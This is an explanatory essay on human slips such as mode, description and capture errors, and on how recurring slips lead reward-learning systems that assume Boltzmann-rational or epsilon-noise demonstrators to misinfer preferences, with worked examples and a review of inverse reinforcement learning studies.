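Experiments with text editors show that people make fewer mode errors when the mode is easier to perceive. In Monk's *Mode Errors* (1986), each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. This cut mode errors by a third, according to Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*. The sound came only after each keystroke, so it could warn people about the next one but not prevent the first wrong one.

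Sellen and colleagues tested signals that people could notice before they acted. They recruited 12 experienced users of vi, a text editor with separate modes for inserting text and moving around, and 12 people who had never used it. Everyone used a simplified copy of vi to find 75 words in capital letters and insert "errorerror" after each one. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped and showed a digit, and they had to click the matching button before returning to the text. These interruptions gave people many chances to lose track of the mode.

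Each person worked in four conditions. They either switched modes with two keys or held down a foot pedal while inserting text, and the screen either turned dark pink in insert mode or stayed white. The researchers counted a mode error when someone typed cursor commands in insert mode or began typing "errorerror" in navigation mode.

Both signals reduced mode errors, but the pedal worked better. The choice between pedal and keys explained 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in error counts, depending on how the researchers counted errors, while the screen colour explained 4 to 5 per cent. For experienced users, the colour helped when they switched modes with keys but not when they used the pedal. People with the pedal also resumed editing faster after an interruption, which suggests they spent less time working out the mode. The colour had no detectable effect on how quickly people resumed.

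The pedal helped mainly because people had to hold it down to keep inserting, rather than because it left their hands free. A second experiment tested this with 15 experienced users and a pedal that they pressed once to start inserting and again to stop. They made more mode errors with this pedal than with the one they held, and by the stricter of two ways of counting, it was no better than the keyboard. The experiment does not show whether the effort of pressing matters or just the feeling of pressure. Sellen and colleagues suggest testing this by applying pressure to a person's arm while a mode is active.

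In the first experiment, experts made more mode errors on average than novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can be less careful because they can fix errors so quickly. If so, this partly supports the Boltzmann-rational model, in which errors with minor consequences are common. But the pedal, like time pressure in the remapping experiment, changed the error rate while the task stayed the same, which a single noise setting cannot explain.

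The experiments also show how hard it is to recognise mode errors in a log, even for researchers who know what everyone is trying to do. Experts often pressed Escape, the key that leaves insert mode, when they were already in navigation mode. This was probably a precaution, since an extra Escape only makes the computer beep, but it might have been a mode error. The classification mattered, because the second pedal beat the keyboard only when the researchers counted these keystrokes as errors. A learner could also wrongly conclude that experts like pressing Escape, when they are actually using an extra keystroke to be sure of the mode.

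Other keystrokes looked like mode errors but were slips of timing. People knew which mode they wanted but pressed a letter a fraction of a second before the pedal went down. Sellen and colleagues classed errors with gaps of less than 200 milliseconds as timing slips. They found 18 with the held pedal in the second experiment, or about one for every 60 insertions if all 15 people completed the task. In a log that recorded only the order of events, these slips would look the same as real mode errors.

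### A joystick whose axes change meaning

The same problem occurs in demonstration data from robot arms. A wheelchair-mounted arm can have up to seven independent movements, but the user's input device often controls only two or three at once. According to *Point and Go* (2025), the standard solution is mode switching, in which the user chooses which movements the joystick controls. Pushing the stick forward might move the hand forward in one mode and tilt it in another.

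Suppose a user has just poured water from a pitcher with the arm in wrist mode. They want to move the pitcher forward and put it down, but they forget to switch modes. They push the stick forward, the hand tilts, and water runs onto the table. In a log of only the arm's movements, this would look like a deliberate pour onto the table. The same error could happen after many pours, because each one leaves the arm in wrist mode. To show that the same push would have been correct in the other mode, the log would need to include the joystick position and the mode.

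Designers of these systems know about mode errors. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes a robot that people with severe motor impairments operate through a screen, with separate modes for looking, driving, adjusting the robot's height, moving the hand and rotating it. To help prevent mode errors, each mode looks different on the screen. In the looking mode, for example, the cursor becomes a pair of eyeballs.

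For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used the JACO robot arm daily at home. The users said that remembering the mode took a lot of concentration. Employees of the manufacturer said that forgetting it could be "a real nightmare" for the user. The arm showed its mode only through a pattern of four small lights.

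The researchers also had six able-bodied people use a similar arm to dial a telephone number, pour water and unscrew a jar. Switching modes took up 17.4 per cent of their time. They averaged more than 100 switches each over roughly half an hour and didn't get noticeably faster. *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-physical Systems* reports a similar share, about 15 per cent. These figures indicate how often people could make a mode error, not how often they do.

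Not every odd movement under modal control comes from a slip. Herlant and colleagues had 15 people steer a simulated robot across a flat map, using the same two keys for vertical and horizontal movement and the space bar to switch between them. On one map, nearly everyone took a short cut through a diagonal tunnel, which required several switches. When the researchers made each switch take a second, some people went the long way round. They did this to avoid the delay, not because they had slipped or begun to dislike tunnels. A learner that recorded only the route would miss that reason.

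Modes can mislead a learner even when nobody makes an error. Many assistive robots try to predict a user's goal from joystick input. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni found that this works especially well when people behave as the standard noise models assume, but that the advantage disappears under modal control. They attribute this to the way modes restrict what a person can do at any moment. Someone who wants an object on the right may first have to move the arm up. Slips would make prediction even harder.

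The data still enter learning systems. *Learning Control Sharing Strategies* used people's joystick signals as demonstrations from which a robot could learn when to switch modes. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021) point out in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* that most assistive systems also treat the signal they measure as the one the person meant to send. They tested an alternative with ten people who controlled a simulated robot through a straw, using hard and soft sips and puffs to move it or change its mode.

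Before the main task, Gopinath and colleagues tested two possible sources of error separately. In one test, people saw a robot action and had to choose the breath that would produce it, which showed how well they remembered the controls. In the other, they saw the name of a breath, such as "soft puff", and had to produce it. From the results, the researchers built an error profile for each person, which the system used to block or correct commands that were probably unintended. With this help, people finished faster and switched modes less often. The study was small, but its method is useful because the researchers knew from the prompts what each person intended, and a log of ordinary use has no such prompts.

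### The wrong object

Designers can remove modes by giving every function its own control. But *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (Johnson, 2020) notes that people may then pick the wrong control more often, which is a description error. A learner that has measured someone's slips on the old interface therefore cannot assume that the same slips will occur on the new one.

Norman attributes description errors to specifying the target too loosely. One of his informants meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup. Both stood on the counter in glass containers. If the intention amounts to "the glass container on the counter", the oil fits it as well as the rice does. Other incidents in his collection follow the same pattern.

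| Intended action | What the person did | What the two have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press the tab key | Pressed the space bar | Both were large bars, at opposite ends of the keyboard |
| Unbuckle the seat belt | Unbuckled a watch strap | Both have a buckle |
| Switch off a camera's exposure meter | Took a picture | Both need a button press on the same camera |
| Press a motorcycle's brake with the right foot | Pushed the gear lever with the left foot | Both are foot controls |

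People choose the wrong action in these cases because it resembles the intended one, not because of its value. For someone who wants to get out of a car, undoing a watch strap is no more useful than switching on the radio, but it is more like undoing a seat belt.

Nearness is only one of several forms of resemblance. Johnson's examples include clicking "Reply All" because it is next to "Reply", and opening a calculator instead of a calendar because their icons look similar. One of Norman's informants bit into someone else's bread while their own was several feet away. A learner that looked for confusion only between neighbouring objects would miss such cases.

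Freud thought that slips reveal hidden motives, which would make the wrong choice relevant to what a person wants. Norman gives an example from his own speech that fits this view. While discussing a colleague's talk, he said "reputation" when he meant "representation". The words sound alike, but he acknowledges that a Freudian could easily explain the slip by his concern about the speaker's reputation. He does not dismiss such influences. He thinks most slips have several causes, and his theory does not explain why one similar word replaces another. Resemblance may therefore determine which errors are possible, while a person's concerns make some of them more likely. Even then, the slip would show what was on the person's mind, which may not be what they wanted to do.

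People don't always correct description errors quickly enough for a learner to notice. The informant who poured orange juice into a coffee cup drank the juice, and noticed the slip only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice in the cup. Until then, a recording would have shown someone drinking juice from a cup, with no sign that she had meant to use a glass. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, which draws on a diary collection of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, treats noticing an error from its outcome as one of three broad ways people detect their errors.

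Norman's incidents don show how often such confusions happen. The Air Inter investigation comes closer. It estimated one unnoticed error in 100,000 flying hours, but that included both pilots who pressed the wrong button on the A320's panel and pilots who forgot to press the button. The estimate is therefore only a rough upper limit for unnoticed button confusions. The rate for all button confusions could be much higher, because crews usually caught their errors.

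### Slips that fit several categories

In an example from Reason's collection, a man's office telephone rang, and he picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman lists this as a mode error, because the words would have been right if someone had knocked on the door. He adds that a description error seems to be involved, and that it could also be a capture error. The man reached for the telephone and not the door, which counts against a pure mode error because some part of him had recognised the situation correctly.

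Each classification implies something different about when he will do it again. Nobody tested these predictions on him, but they follow from the definitions.

| If the slip is a | He should repeat it mostly when | Would he also say "Hello" to a knock? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode error | He expects a visitor, or has just had one | Yes, when he expects a call |
| Description error | He has only a vague reply in mind, such as "greet the person" | Yes, perhaps about as often |
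| Capture error | He is distracted, and has far more practice at answering the door | Rarely, because the habit is weaker |

A single incident is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a long record might be. Capture would be more likely if he had many visitors and few calls and made the slip in only one direction, while a mode error would be more likely if the slips clustered around appointments. More than one cause could also operate at once, in which case he would slip most often when distracted and expecting a visitor.

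Experts don't always agree on the categories either. In one of Johnson's examples, a person swipes with two fingers to scroll while in Google Maps, where the gesture zooms. Johnson calls this a description slip, the right action on the wrong object. By Norman's definition it could equally be a mode error, because the gesture would have been right in another situation. Here, both labels imply that the slip will recur on maps and not on ordinary pages.

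Slips can be harder to tell from mistakes. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency service sent the whole state a false warning of a missile attack. His superiors had planned a drill, but an investigation found that he did not realise this and sent the alert on purpose. Johnson calls it a slip from the officials' point of view and a mistake from the employee's. It also resembles a mode error, because his action would have been right in a real attack, and drills and real alerts used the same screens. The label matters little for working out what he wanted. He wanted to warn people of an attack he believed was real, and he would not have sent the alert if he had known about the drill.

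In other cases, the classification changes which actions a learner should treat as evidence of what the user wants. On the arm that Herlant and colleagues tested, one button selected the mode for moving the hand, another selected wrist mode, and pressing both selected the gripper. Users had to time the double press precisely, because releasing one button too early could select the wrong mode. Suppose a log shows that a user often tilts the hand for no obvious reason. If the user keeps forgetting to leave wrist mode, the unwanted tilts will come a while after the last button press, and a tilt just after a switch to wrist mode is probably deliberate. If the user keeps fumbling the buttons, the unwanted tilts will come just after a switch. A learner designed for the wrong kind of slip would ignore the intended tilts and treat the accidental ones as evidence.

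## Why noise models read a repeated slip as a preference

Most reward learners have no model of slips at all. They can fit a demonstrator's behaviour only with a reward function and a noise level, so a slip that keeps recurring has to go into one or the other. The argument that it ends up in the reward runs as follows:

1. Some slips recur in particular circumstances and lead to the same wrong action each time.
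2. Under the noise models, one action can be more common than another only if it is worth more.
3. The learner therefore cannot treat the pattern as error, and has to change the reward to fit it.
4. Under the new reward, the slip is something the demonstrator wants.

The experiments on habits and modes support the opening claim. The other claims are about the learner's arithmetic, and small examples are enough to test them.

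### Early versions of the argument

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman warned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) that if a person repeatedly fails to choose an option they prefer, a learner that treats the failures as unstructured error may conclude that the person doesn't prefer it. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

They also ran a small simulation in which an agent walks through a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. On two of three trips it ends up at a doughnut shop. On the other it takes a long way round to avoid the shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A learner whose model allowed for temptation, meaning that the agent might overvalue rewards close at hand, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A learner without temptation in its model inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain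 the café trip only as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. This is not a clear majority, but it shows that many people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. They may be more likely to equate the two when the behaviour is their own. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes research in which people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions, although those intentions were worse predictors of their behaviour. It suggests that people notice what they keep doing and infer a goal that would explain it, which is roughly what a reward learner does.

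Giving in to temptation isn't a slip, because the person means to eat the doughnut when they walk into the shop. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans gave examples closer to slips. In one, a person keeps forgetting their login passwords and has to reset them. A program watching the keystrokes might infer that they intend to keep resetting passwords. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. As with the missed turning, the cause could be a mistake (they believe it works), a slip (they picked up the wrong pill) or a real preference (they want its side effects).

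### The clerk and the two folders

Suppose a clerk has to file a certain kind of record in folder B. For years these records went in folder A, and the clerk still reaches for A out of habit. Filing a record in B is worth 1 unit more than filing it in A, and the clerk would move any misfiled record if they noticed it. The clerk files six out of ten records in A.

The learner's model does not include the habit. It starts with equal probability on two hypotheses, that B is better by 1 and that A is better by 1.

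Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2, the clerk picks the better folder with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the worse one with probability 0.12. Each record in A is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as probable if A is better as it is if B is better. Each record in B favours B by the same factor. The four records in B cancel four of those in A, and the remaining two give odds of e² × e² = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, that A is better.

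Under the epsilon-noise model with ε = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so each record multiplies the odds by 19. The two remaining records give odds of 19², or 361 to 1.

| Records filed in A | Odds that A is better, Boltzmann (β = 2) | Odds that A is better, epsilon-noise (ε = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 10 | e⁴, about 55 to 1 | 19², or 361 to 1 |
| 60 of 100 | e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 19²⁰, about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 |

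Errors caused by noise usually cancel out as data accumulates, because they point in different directions. The clerk's slips all point towards A, so more data makes the learner surer of the wrong answer. The Boltzmann learner gave the truth a probability of one half before it saw any records, and gives it less than 2 per cent after ten. It would have done better to ignore the records, and Chan and colleagues found the same outcome in simulations with other biases. A learner that knew about the habit could reach the opposite conclusion from the same ten records, because a clerk who wanted A would have little reason to put four of them in B.

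Checking the learner's predictions would not expose the error. Assuming that the clerk wants A correctly predicts six records in ten, while assuming that the clerk wants B, without accounting for slips, predicts only four. Steinhardt and Evans describe a more extreme case, in which someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 per cent of the days. A system that understands the goal could be right every day, but a small flaw in its understanding would be enough to make it less accurate than the first system.

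### Blaming the noise instead

The odds in the table are so extreme partly because the learner had only two hypotheses and a fixed β. If it can also consider preferences of other sizes, the hypothesis that best fits six records in ten, with β = 2, is that A is better by 0.2. Among the hypotheses on which B is at least as good, the best is that the folders are equally good and the clerk is equally likely to choose either. After ten records, the odds between these two hypotheses are only 1.2 to 1. If the proportion stays the same, they rise to about 7.5 to 1 after 100 records and more than 500 million to 1 after 1,000, so the learner still becomes sure of the wrong answer, but more slowly.

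Letting the learner estimate β gives the same result, because the records determine only β multiplied by the difference in value. The claim that the learner has to change the reward is a little too strong, because it can also infer that the clerk is very noisy. But noise can at most make the two folders equally likely, since no value of β or ε makes the worse folder the more common choice.

In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan, a commuter has three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the reward function is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each trip as independent. If the reward function can be revised, the model counts each of the four trips as evidence that the commuter prefers route A.

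A learner that can adjust both may alternate between the two explanations. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working on it lowers her utility by 1 unit. The reward for finishing, which the learner has to estimate, shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would therefore do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

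The learner assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After watching her put the task off for six days, it was very confident that the reward was worth less to her than the work. When she then finished the task, its estimate returned almost to the starting point, because it now attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might overvalue the present, never became confident that she didn't care. Procrastination isn't a slip, but a learner without a model of slips would likewise have to explain them by either a wrong reward or heavy noise.

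### Most slips are rare

The clerk slips unusually often, more than half the time. In the coffee and fruit experiments, typical slip rates were below 10 per cent. Some systems learn rewards by asking people which of two behaviours is better, and *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites previously measured human error rates of 12 to 37 per cent in such comparisons. If the clerk had misfiled only three records in ten, both noise models would have favoured B.

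This objection is largely right about which action the learner prefers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data, and a demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally. They proved that the learner is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if and only if the best action in each state is always the one the demonstrator takes most often. An online summary with the same title gives the example of a demonstrator with epsilon noise. A Boltzmann learner has the wrong model of this demonstrator's errors but still learns which actions are best.

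With two folders, the condition holds if the clerk slips less than half the time. With three, the limit depends on where the slips go. If they are split evenly between the two wrong folders, the clerk can slip almost two-thirds of the time and B will still be the most common choice. If they all go to A out of habit, the limit is still one half. So capture errors are more likely to mislead a learner than the same number of scattered errors.

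Simulations with language models show a similar threshold. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained models on simulated human judgements, some of which contained cognitive biases. With a fixed β, a model gave the correct answer 48 per cent of the time when biased and unbiased judgements were equally common, but less than 2 per cent when biased judgements outnumbered unbiased ones three to one. Other fixed values of β did no better.

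However, a low overall slip rate does not guarantee a low rate in every situation. Suppose the clerk files 100 records, ten of them just before a deadline. Six of those ten go into A by habit and the other 94 records go into B, so the overall slip rate is 6 per cent. A learner that lets the clerk's preference vary with the deadline will treat the ten hurried records separately. For those ten, the earlier calculation under the Boltzmann model gives odds of 55 to 1 that the clerk wants folder A when a deadline is near. The remapping experiment suggests that such a cluster of slips is realistic, since well-practised people who were usually accurate often pressed the old key when they had to respond early.

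*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning a task. It shows that if a demonstrator's average loss from errors shrinks towards zero with experience, a system can identify good actions just by assuming that the latest choice was the best one. This would not work for the clerk, who loses 1 unit on six records in ten, an average of 0.6 units per record, for as long as the habit lasts.

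### The right order but the wrong strength

Slips below the threshold still distort the inferred reward. With plenty of data, a Boltzmann learner can work out β times the advantage of B from the clerk's choices. This product equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of filings in B to filings in A. The true advantage is 1 throughout the table below.

| Share of records filed in A | β × advantage of B | Inferred advantage of B if β = 2 |
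| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 12% | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 | −0.20 |

The learner correctly estimates how much the clerk cares only when the clerk's slip rate happens to match the one that β implies. It underestimates this if a stronger habit causes more slips, and overestimates it if the clerk is unusually careful.

This matters when the learner has to make trade-offs. Suppose filing an invoice or a contract correctly is worth 1. The clerk has an old habit with invoices and misfiles 30 per cent of them, but only 5 per cent of contracts. At β = 2, the learner infers a value of 0.42 for a correctly filed invoice and 1.47 for a contract. If an assistant using these values had time to refile either two invoices or one contract, it would choose the contract, although the two invoices are worth twice as much.

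Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper also proves that a Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The learner can be wrong about β but about nothing else in the model. When slip rates depend on habit as well as value, as with the invoices and contracts, this guarantee fails even if the best action is always the most common.

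*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), reaches a more pessimistic result. If the learner can consider every reward function, even very small departures from the assumed behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. This can happen when a preference is weak. If B is better by only 0.01 and β is 2, a clerk with no bad habits will choose B 50.5 per cent of the time. A habit that diverts one in fifty of those records lowers B's share to 49.5 per cent, and the learner gets the preference backwards.

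That result is a serious obstacle to proving that a learner will be accurate, but it is weaker evidence that rare slips do much harm in practice. The paper's measure of error ignores the overall scale of the reward, so reversing a trivial preference can count as much as reversing an important one. When the demonstrator has a strong preference and rarely slips, the learner will still correctly infer which option the demonstrator prefers.

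### A single costly deletion

Under the Boltzmann model, a single slip can mislead the learner if the stakes were high. Norman's typist, who deleted a manuscript while trying to insert a word, is an example. Suppose the learner treats the moment as a choice between deleting the text and carrying on, and compares two hypotheses. On the first, losing the text is 10 units worse for the typist than carrying on. On the second, the two actions are equally good, so each has a probability of one half. The learner therefore takes the deletion as evidence that the typist doesn't mind losing the text.

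| What the learner assumes | Chance of deletion if it costs 10 | Odds in favour of "no cost" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.0045% | about 11,000 to 1 |
| Epsilon-noise, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| The typist's true slip rate, here 2% | 2% | 25 to 1 |

A learner using the true slip rate should still treat the deletion as some evidence that the typist didn't mind losing the text. But the Boltzmann learner overstates that evidence by a factor of about 440, which can reverse its conclusion. Suppose both learners start with reasonable odds of 1,000 to 1 that the typist wants to keep the manuscript. After the deletion, the learner using the true slip rate still puts the odds at 40 to 1 that the typist wants to keep it, while the Boltzmann learner puts them at 11 to 1 that the typist doesn't.

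The problem doesn't depend on simplifying the choice to two options. If the editor offers 20 commands and all the others are harmless, the Boltzmann odds rise to about 21,000 to 1, while the odds at the true slip rate fall to 2.5 to 1.

The epsilon-noise model does much better here because its error rate does not depend on the stakes. Some researchers have added this feature to the Boltzmann model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trains a system on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The paper assumes a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, on the grounds that human error never falls to zero, however large the difference between the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper did not explain the 10 per cent figure, and estimates that probability from data instead.

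In the deletion example, the same adjustment reduces the odds from 11,000:1 to about 10:1. In the clerk example, it lowers the odds in favour of folder A only from 55:1 to 29:1. Random answers can explain an occasional disaster, but they are equally likely to go to either folder, so they cannot explain a habit that favours one.

A longer record would partly correct the Boltzmann learner's estimate of what the typist wants. Each time the typist could delete the text but doesn't, the learner's odds that deletion is costly roughly double, so 14 such occasions outweigh one deletion. At a slip rate of 2 per cent, there would be about 49 for every deletion. The learner would then conclude correctly that the typist wants to keep the text, but it would underestimate how much. With β = 1, it would infer a cost of 3.9 from a 2 per cent slip rate, whether the true cost is 10 or 1,000. Higher stakes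 don't make slips from misreading the mode much rarer, so the learner will underestimate the cost most where the losses are greatest.

### Limits on the reward function

So far the learner has been able to assign a value to anything the demonstrator did. In practice, designers often restrict the reward function to a few features of the situation, such as distance or time. Whether this helps depends on what the restriction rules out.

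It helps if the learner has to use the same reward in situations where the person slips and in situations where they don't. For example, the clerk misfiled only records near a deadline. If the reward can't depend on the deadline, the learner has to fit all 100 records together. Because 94 of them went into B, it will correctly infer that the clerk wants B and treat the other six as noise. A reward function that can give each action its own value in each circumstance can reproduce every habit the clerk has. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that learning a highly flexible reward becomes equivalent to imitation.

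In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that the set must include the true one. If the clerk wants urgent records in A, perhaps because a colleague collects them from there, a learner that ignores deadlines will never learn that preference.

A restriction can also spread the error to new situations. Suppose folder A is closer to the clerk's desk, and the learner assumes that all filing preferences depend only on walking distance. The learner then treats six records in A as evidence that the clerk dislikes walking. In a new office, an assistant trained on this reward would put everything in the nearest drawer, including records that the clerk had always filed correctly. A learner that gave each folder its own value would have been wrong only about A and B.

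Something similar can happen when a person physically corrects a robot. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) considers a robot that carries a coffee mug and has learned to adjust its distance from the table. If the person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, a goal the robot cannot represent, a robot with a fixed β attributes the push to the feature it knows about, learns a preference the person doesn't have and starts to oscillate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) calls this "unintended learning".

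The 2020 method estimates β from how well the robot's known features account for each push. When none of them fits, the estimate falls and the robot learns less from the push. This could also help with slips that make no sense under any reward the learner can represent. But it would probably miss many capture errors, because the captured action is usually sensible for someone with a different goal, as filing a record in A would be for a clerk who wanted it there.

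### How far the argument reaches

A noise model can represent a recurring slip in a single choice between two actions. If the clerk misfiles 30 per cent of records, a β of 0.85 reproduces that rate while keeping B better by 1. But if the same clerk slips 30 per cent of the time with invoices and 5 per cent with contracts, and the stakes are equal, no single β can fit both rates. Measured slip rates vary with practice, time pressure and the design of the controls, so a learner with one noise setting is likely to misjudge how much people care about different things, even when slips are fairly rare.

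With plenty of data and a clear preference, the learner gets the preference backwards only if the wrong action is more common than the right one in some situation, and the reward function can either treat that situation separately or carry the error into it from elsewhere. Strong habits under time pressure can probably meet these conditions, but most everyday slips don't. The danger from a single slip is more specific to the Boltzmann model and arises mainly when the stakes are high and the learner has little data.

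## How much a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

The clerk only chooses between two folders, but since 2019 researchers have measured how much harm a wrong demonstrator model does in longer tasks, where each action changes what the demonstrator can do next. Most of their demonstrators had planning biases, such as looking too few steps ahead or overrating their chances of success. These errors are mistakes, not slips, so the results bear on capture and mode errors only indirectly.

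### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by having their system learn from data how the demonstrator plans.

A learner can't infer both the reward and the demonstrator's way of planning from behaviour without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable way of planning. Behaviour that looks perfect could even come from someone who wants the opposite and is as bad as possible at getting it. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, and tested two additional assumptions separately. In one test, they gave the learner the true reward for some of the tasks, which it used to infer how the demonstrator plans. In the other, they provided no rewards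 but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the learner to imitate simulated optimal agents and adjusted it from there.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators made no random errors. One of these was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and the learner with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the share of the available reward that an agent would collect by planning for the inferred reward function.

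| Learner | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy version of the optimal one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns the planning, with some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns the planning, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator, plans exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

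Learning how the demonstrator plans worked better on average than either fixed assumption, and it helped most with noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards. For one such demonstrator, the learner with known rewards scored 98.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The first four learners used a neural network that only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1 per cent, about ten points above the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. This holds for demonstrators who make no random errors, but not for the average over all twelve demonstrators.

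The exact planner's results also show that, in these tasks, ignoring a demonstrator's random errors could do far more harm than ignoring a planning bias. The planner scored at least 87 per cent with every demonstrator who made no random errors, including the biased ones, but less than 10 per cent with two of the noisy ones.

Shah and colleagues also removed the near-optimal starting point from their second learner. It then collected only 2.6 per cent of the reward, but it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, more than any other learner. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, although its inferred reward was nearly as good as the true one. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good, but the contrast is still a clear reason not to judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts moves.

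### Biases built into the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues took a more systematic approach in 2021. They took the Bellman equation, which is used to calculate action values, and changed one part of it at a time to create different biases.

| Part altered | Alteration | Resulting bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of the best action | An average that favours better actions | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes, or good ones, seem more probable than they are | Illusion of control, optimism |
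| Size of rewards | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses weigh more | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | The most intense moment counts, not the total | Neglect of duration |
| Weight on the future | Later rewards count for too little or not at all | Short-sightedness |

They simulated the demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the learner's answer could not be checked. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps at a time and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

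The measure of error was log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that considers all 64 reward functions equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 could end up with a higher loss after watching a biased demonstrator than if it had kept its initial beliefs. In a small grid, for instance, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to the nearer of two rewards because it cannot see the other. A Boltzmann learner infers that the farther reward cannot be worth much more.

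Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, which may be one reason these results look worse than those of Shah and colleagues. A learner that gives the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, even if the reward function it prefers would lead to nearly the same actions. Shah and colleagues measured the reward collected, and on that measure a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality still achieved 80 per cent on average.

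In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias in the demonstrator but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did little harm. A learner that assumed the demonstrator gave later rewards less weight still beat the Boltzmann learner when the demonstrator actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

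A biased demonstrator could reveal more than a rational one if the learner knew the exact bias, because a rational person may act the same way under many reward functions. With enough data, this was true for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. In a driving simulation, the learner had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight, so the learner's belief in the true weight stayed at about 25 per cent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if speed mattered enough, which raised the learner's belief to about 50 per cent, as measured by log loss.

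### Fitting β to the person

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann-rational model and measure β for each person. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators, who pursued each of four reward functions known to the learner five times. The learner chose the β that best explained those demonstrations, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five new ones.

A fitted β led to better decisions than a default of 1 when demonstrators were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic. Roughly the same β fitted short-sighted demonstrators best under every reward function, so a value measured on known tasks also worked on new ones. The best value for optimists varied more with the reward. A learner with the exact model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

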